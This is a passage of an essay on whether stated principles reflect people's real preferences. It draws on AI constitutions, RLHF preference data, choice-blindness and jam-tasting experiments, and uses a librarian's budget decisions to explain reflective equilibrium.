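Guessing would reproduce 50 percent of the choices, so the principles do better than chance, but they still get many choices wrong. Some of these errors are unavoidable because people who see the same two answers don't always prefer the same one.

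Another problem, evident in the agreement figures, is that a list of principles doesn't determine a choice. Suppose the list is "be brief", "be friendly" and "be accurate", and answer A is briefer and friendlier while answer B is more accurate. A majority vote among the principles favors A, but a reader who thinks accuracy matters most would pick B, and both choices follow the list. Clifford and colleagues therefore argue that a constitution should be judged together with whatever applies it. A formula with weights would determine the choice, but somebody would have to find the weights.

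The wording of a principle can also be ambiguous. Two language models agreed 73 percent of the time on which answer a principle favoured, while repeated judgements by the same model agreed about 81 percent of the time. Different lists of principles can also reproduce the same choices equally well, so a list that predicts someone's choices may not give their reasons.

Engineers could ask people which principles they endorse instead. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that people readily endorse abstract principles they have never seriously considered, a pattern the political scientist Philip Converse described in 1964. The wording may also affect their answers. The paper suggests checking whether people give equal support to "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users", which it treats as equivalent. But their meanings differ slightly, since someone can avoid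 deceiving people by saying nothing, and that might explain a difference in support. A better test would use two wordings that clearly mean the same thing.

### What giving reasons can cost

Trying to explain a preference can also change it. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had 49 students taste five strawberry jams. Trained tasters for the magazine *Consumer Reports* had ranked these 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th out of 45. Some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it, while the others answered unrelated questions. The ratings of the students who gave no reasons had an average correlation of 0.55 with the magazine's ranking, compared with 0.11 for those who gave reasons.

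Wilson and Schooler think that people mention whatever is easy to put into words, such as how lumpy a jam is, and then adjust their liking to fit. In a later experiment by Wilson and colleagues, published in 1993, students who explained their feelings about some posters before choosing one to take home were less satisfied with it a few weeks later than students who had just chosen. This result makes it less likely that the students in the jam study disagreed with experts because giving reasons had helped them find their own taste.

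The jam experiment was small, and nobody appears to have repeated it in a large preregistered study. Related findings are mixed. In 2000, John McMackin and Paul Slovic found that giving reasons made people worse at judging how much others would like some advertisements, but better at a task that called for analysis. The claim that people make better complex choices when they are distracted than when they think failed to replicate in a large study in 2015. The evidence suggests that explaining can distort judgements of taste, particularly when the important features are hard to name, but it isn't a reason to avoid careful thought about decisions that call for analysis, such as choosing a mortgage.

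People can also give reasons for choices they never made. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographed faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other one. People noticed only 13 percent of these swaps at the time, a failure the researchers called choice blindness. Some who missed a swap explained their choice by a feature that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

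*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) repeated the trick with 50 people who picked the better of two AI-written answers, the kind of work used to train reward models. In 200 trials, the researchers swapped the chosen answer for the other one, and participants missed 91 percent of the swaps. The paper cites a miss rate of 67 percent from an earlier study of moral attitudes, so people notice swaps somewhat more often when they already held the opinion, but still miss most of them.

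These results show that a fluent explanation is poor evidence of what caused a choice, but not that the choice had no basis. Some participants in *Aligning to Illusions* didn't notice the swap but still gave reasons that fitted the answer they had originally picked, so their preference had apparently survived. People may also choose almost at random between two similar faces or paragraphs, which would leave them little to remember.

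### What a statement makes possible

So a stated value may inaccurately describe the evaluation behind it, and stating it may even do some damage. People still have good reasons to state what they value, because they can do things with a statement that they can't do with a score or a feeling.

One benefit of putting a learned evaluation into words is that people can argue about it. Byrnes points out that an argument has to connect with something the listener already cares about. If someone insists that trousers should have an even number of belt loops, and their only reason is that otherwise the number would be odd, there is nothing more to discuss. But if a driver says she avoids toll roads because they are noisy, a passenger can tell her that this one has a new, quieter surface. She can then use information that her own experience never gave her, as in Greene's argument for explicit goals.

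Statements also help people act together. A head librarian who goes on leave can't pass on her feelings about budgets to her deputy, but she can leave a rule. The deputy may apply it differently, as the language models did with their principles, but the two of them can then discuss a sentence they have both read.

Consistency is harder to check than it sounds. Suppose the librarian has made two decisions by feel. In the first, she could afford either to keep a village branch open for 40 readers who can't get to any other library, or to open the town library on Sundays for 200 readers who can already use it on weekdays. She chose the village branch. In the second, the library van had one free slot, and she could send it either to a hamlet with 10 readers who can't reach another library or to a housing estate with 60 who can. She chose the estate.

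These two preferences are consistent. They concern four different options, and scores of 8 for the village, 6 for Sundays, 7 for the estate and 3 for the hamlet would fit both. A reward model could easily learn them. The conflict appears only when the council asks her why she chose the estate, and she writes, "We should serve as many readers as possible." By that principle she should have chosen Sunday opening, which serves 200 readers, over the village, which serves 40.

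She could keep the principle and change the decision. Perhaps she began her career at the village branch and realizes that she was mostly protecting a building she is fond of. She decides that a reader counts the same wherever they live and opens the town library on Sundays.

Or she could keep both decisions and change the principle, so that each reader with no other library counts as w ordinary readers. Keeping the village branch is justified if 40w is more than 200, so w must be above 5. Sending the van to the estate is justified if 10w is less than 60, so w must be below 6. A weight of 5.5 fits both decisions, with 220 against 200 in the first and 55 against 60 in the second.

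That range is suspiciously narrow. She may care about isolated readers exactly that much, or she may have been reacting to something else, such as closing a branch taking away a service people already have. Another case can help her find out. Suppose she could fund either a library for 20 prisoners, who have no other, or evening opening in town for 90 readers. Any weight above 5 favours the prisoners. If she still prefers evening opening after thinking it over, isolation can't be the whole explanation, and she has to revise the principle again or change her mind about one of the cases.

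In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls called the goal of this process reflective equilibrium. A person goes back and forth between judgements about cases and general principles, revising whichever seems less secure, until the two fit together. Nelson Goodman had earlier described the rules of logic in a similar way. People reject a rule if it leads to inferences they refuse to accept, and they reject an inference if it breaks a rule they refuse to give up.

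Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that making beliefs consistent doesn't make them true. Someone who starts with prejudices may just make them consistent with each other. Huck's neighbours could probably have made their principles and their feelings about slavery fit together quite well. Defenders, most prominently Norman Daniels, reply that the process should also take in rival moral theories and facts about people and society. The neighbours would then have had more to explain away, since much of what they believed about enslaved people was false, but they might still not have changed their minds.

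People who start with the same judgements may also reach different conclusions. Byrnes notes that once someone comes to like a way of thinking, it affects how they deliberate from then on, so the result can depend on the order of the steps, and the process might even loop. If the librarian had adopted her principle before she saw the village branch, she might have dismissed her feeling about it as sentimental. The jam experiment suggests that having to give the council a reason may also change how she feels about the cases themselves. She can reduce this risk by recording her preferences in several cases before anyone asks her to explain them. If a preference shifts later, she will at least notice, and she can ask whether she learned something from the principle or favoured it only because it was easy to write down.
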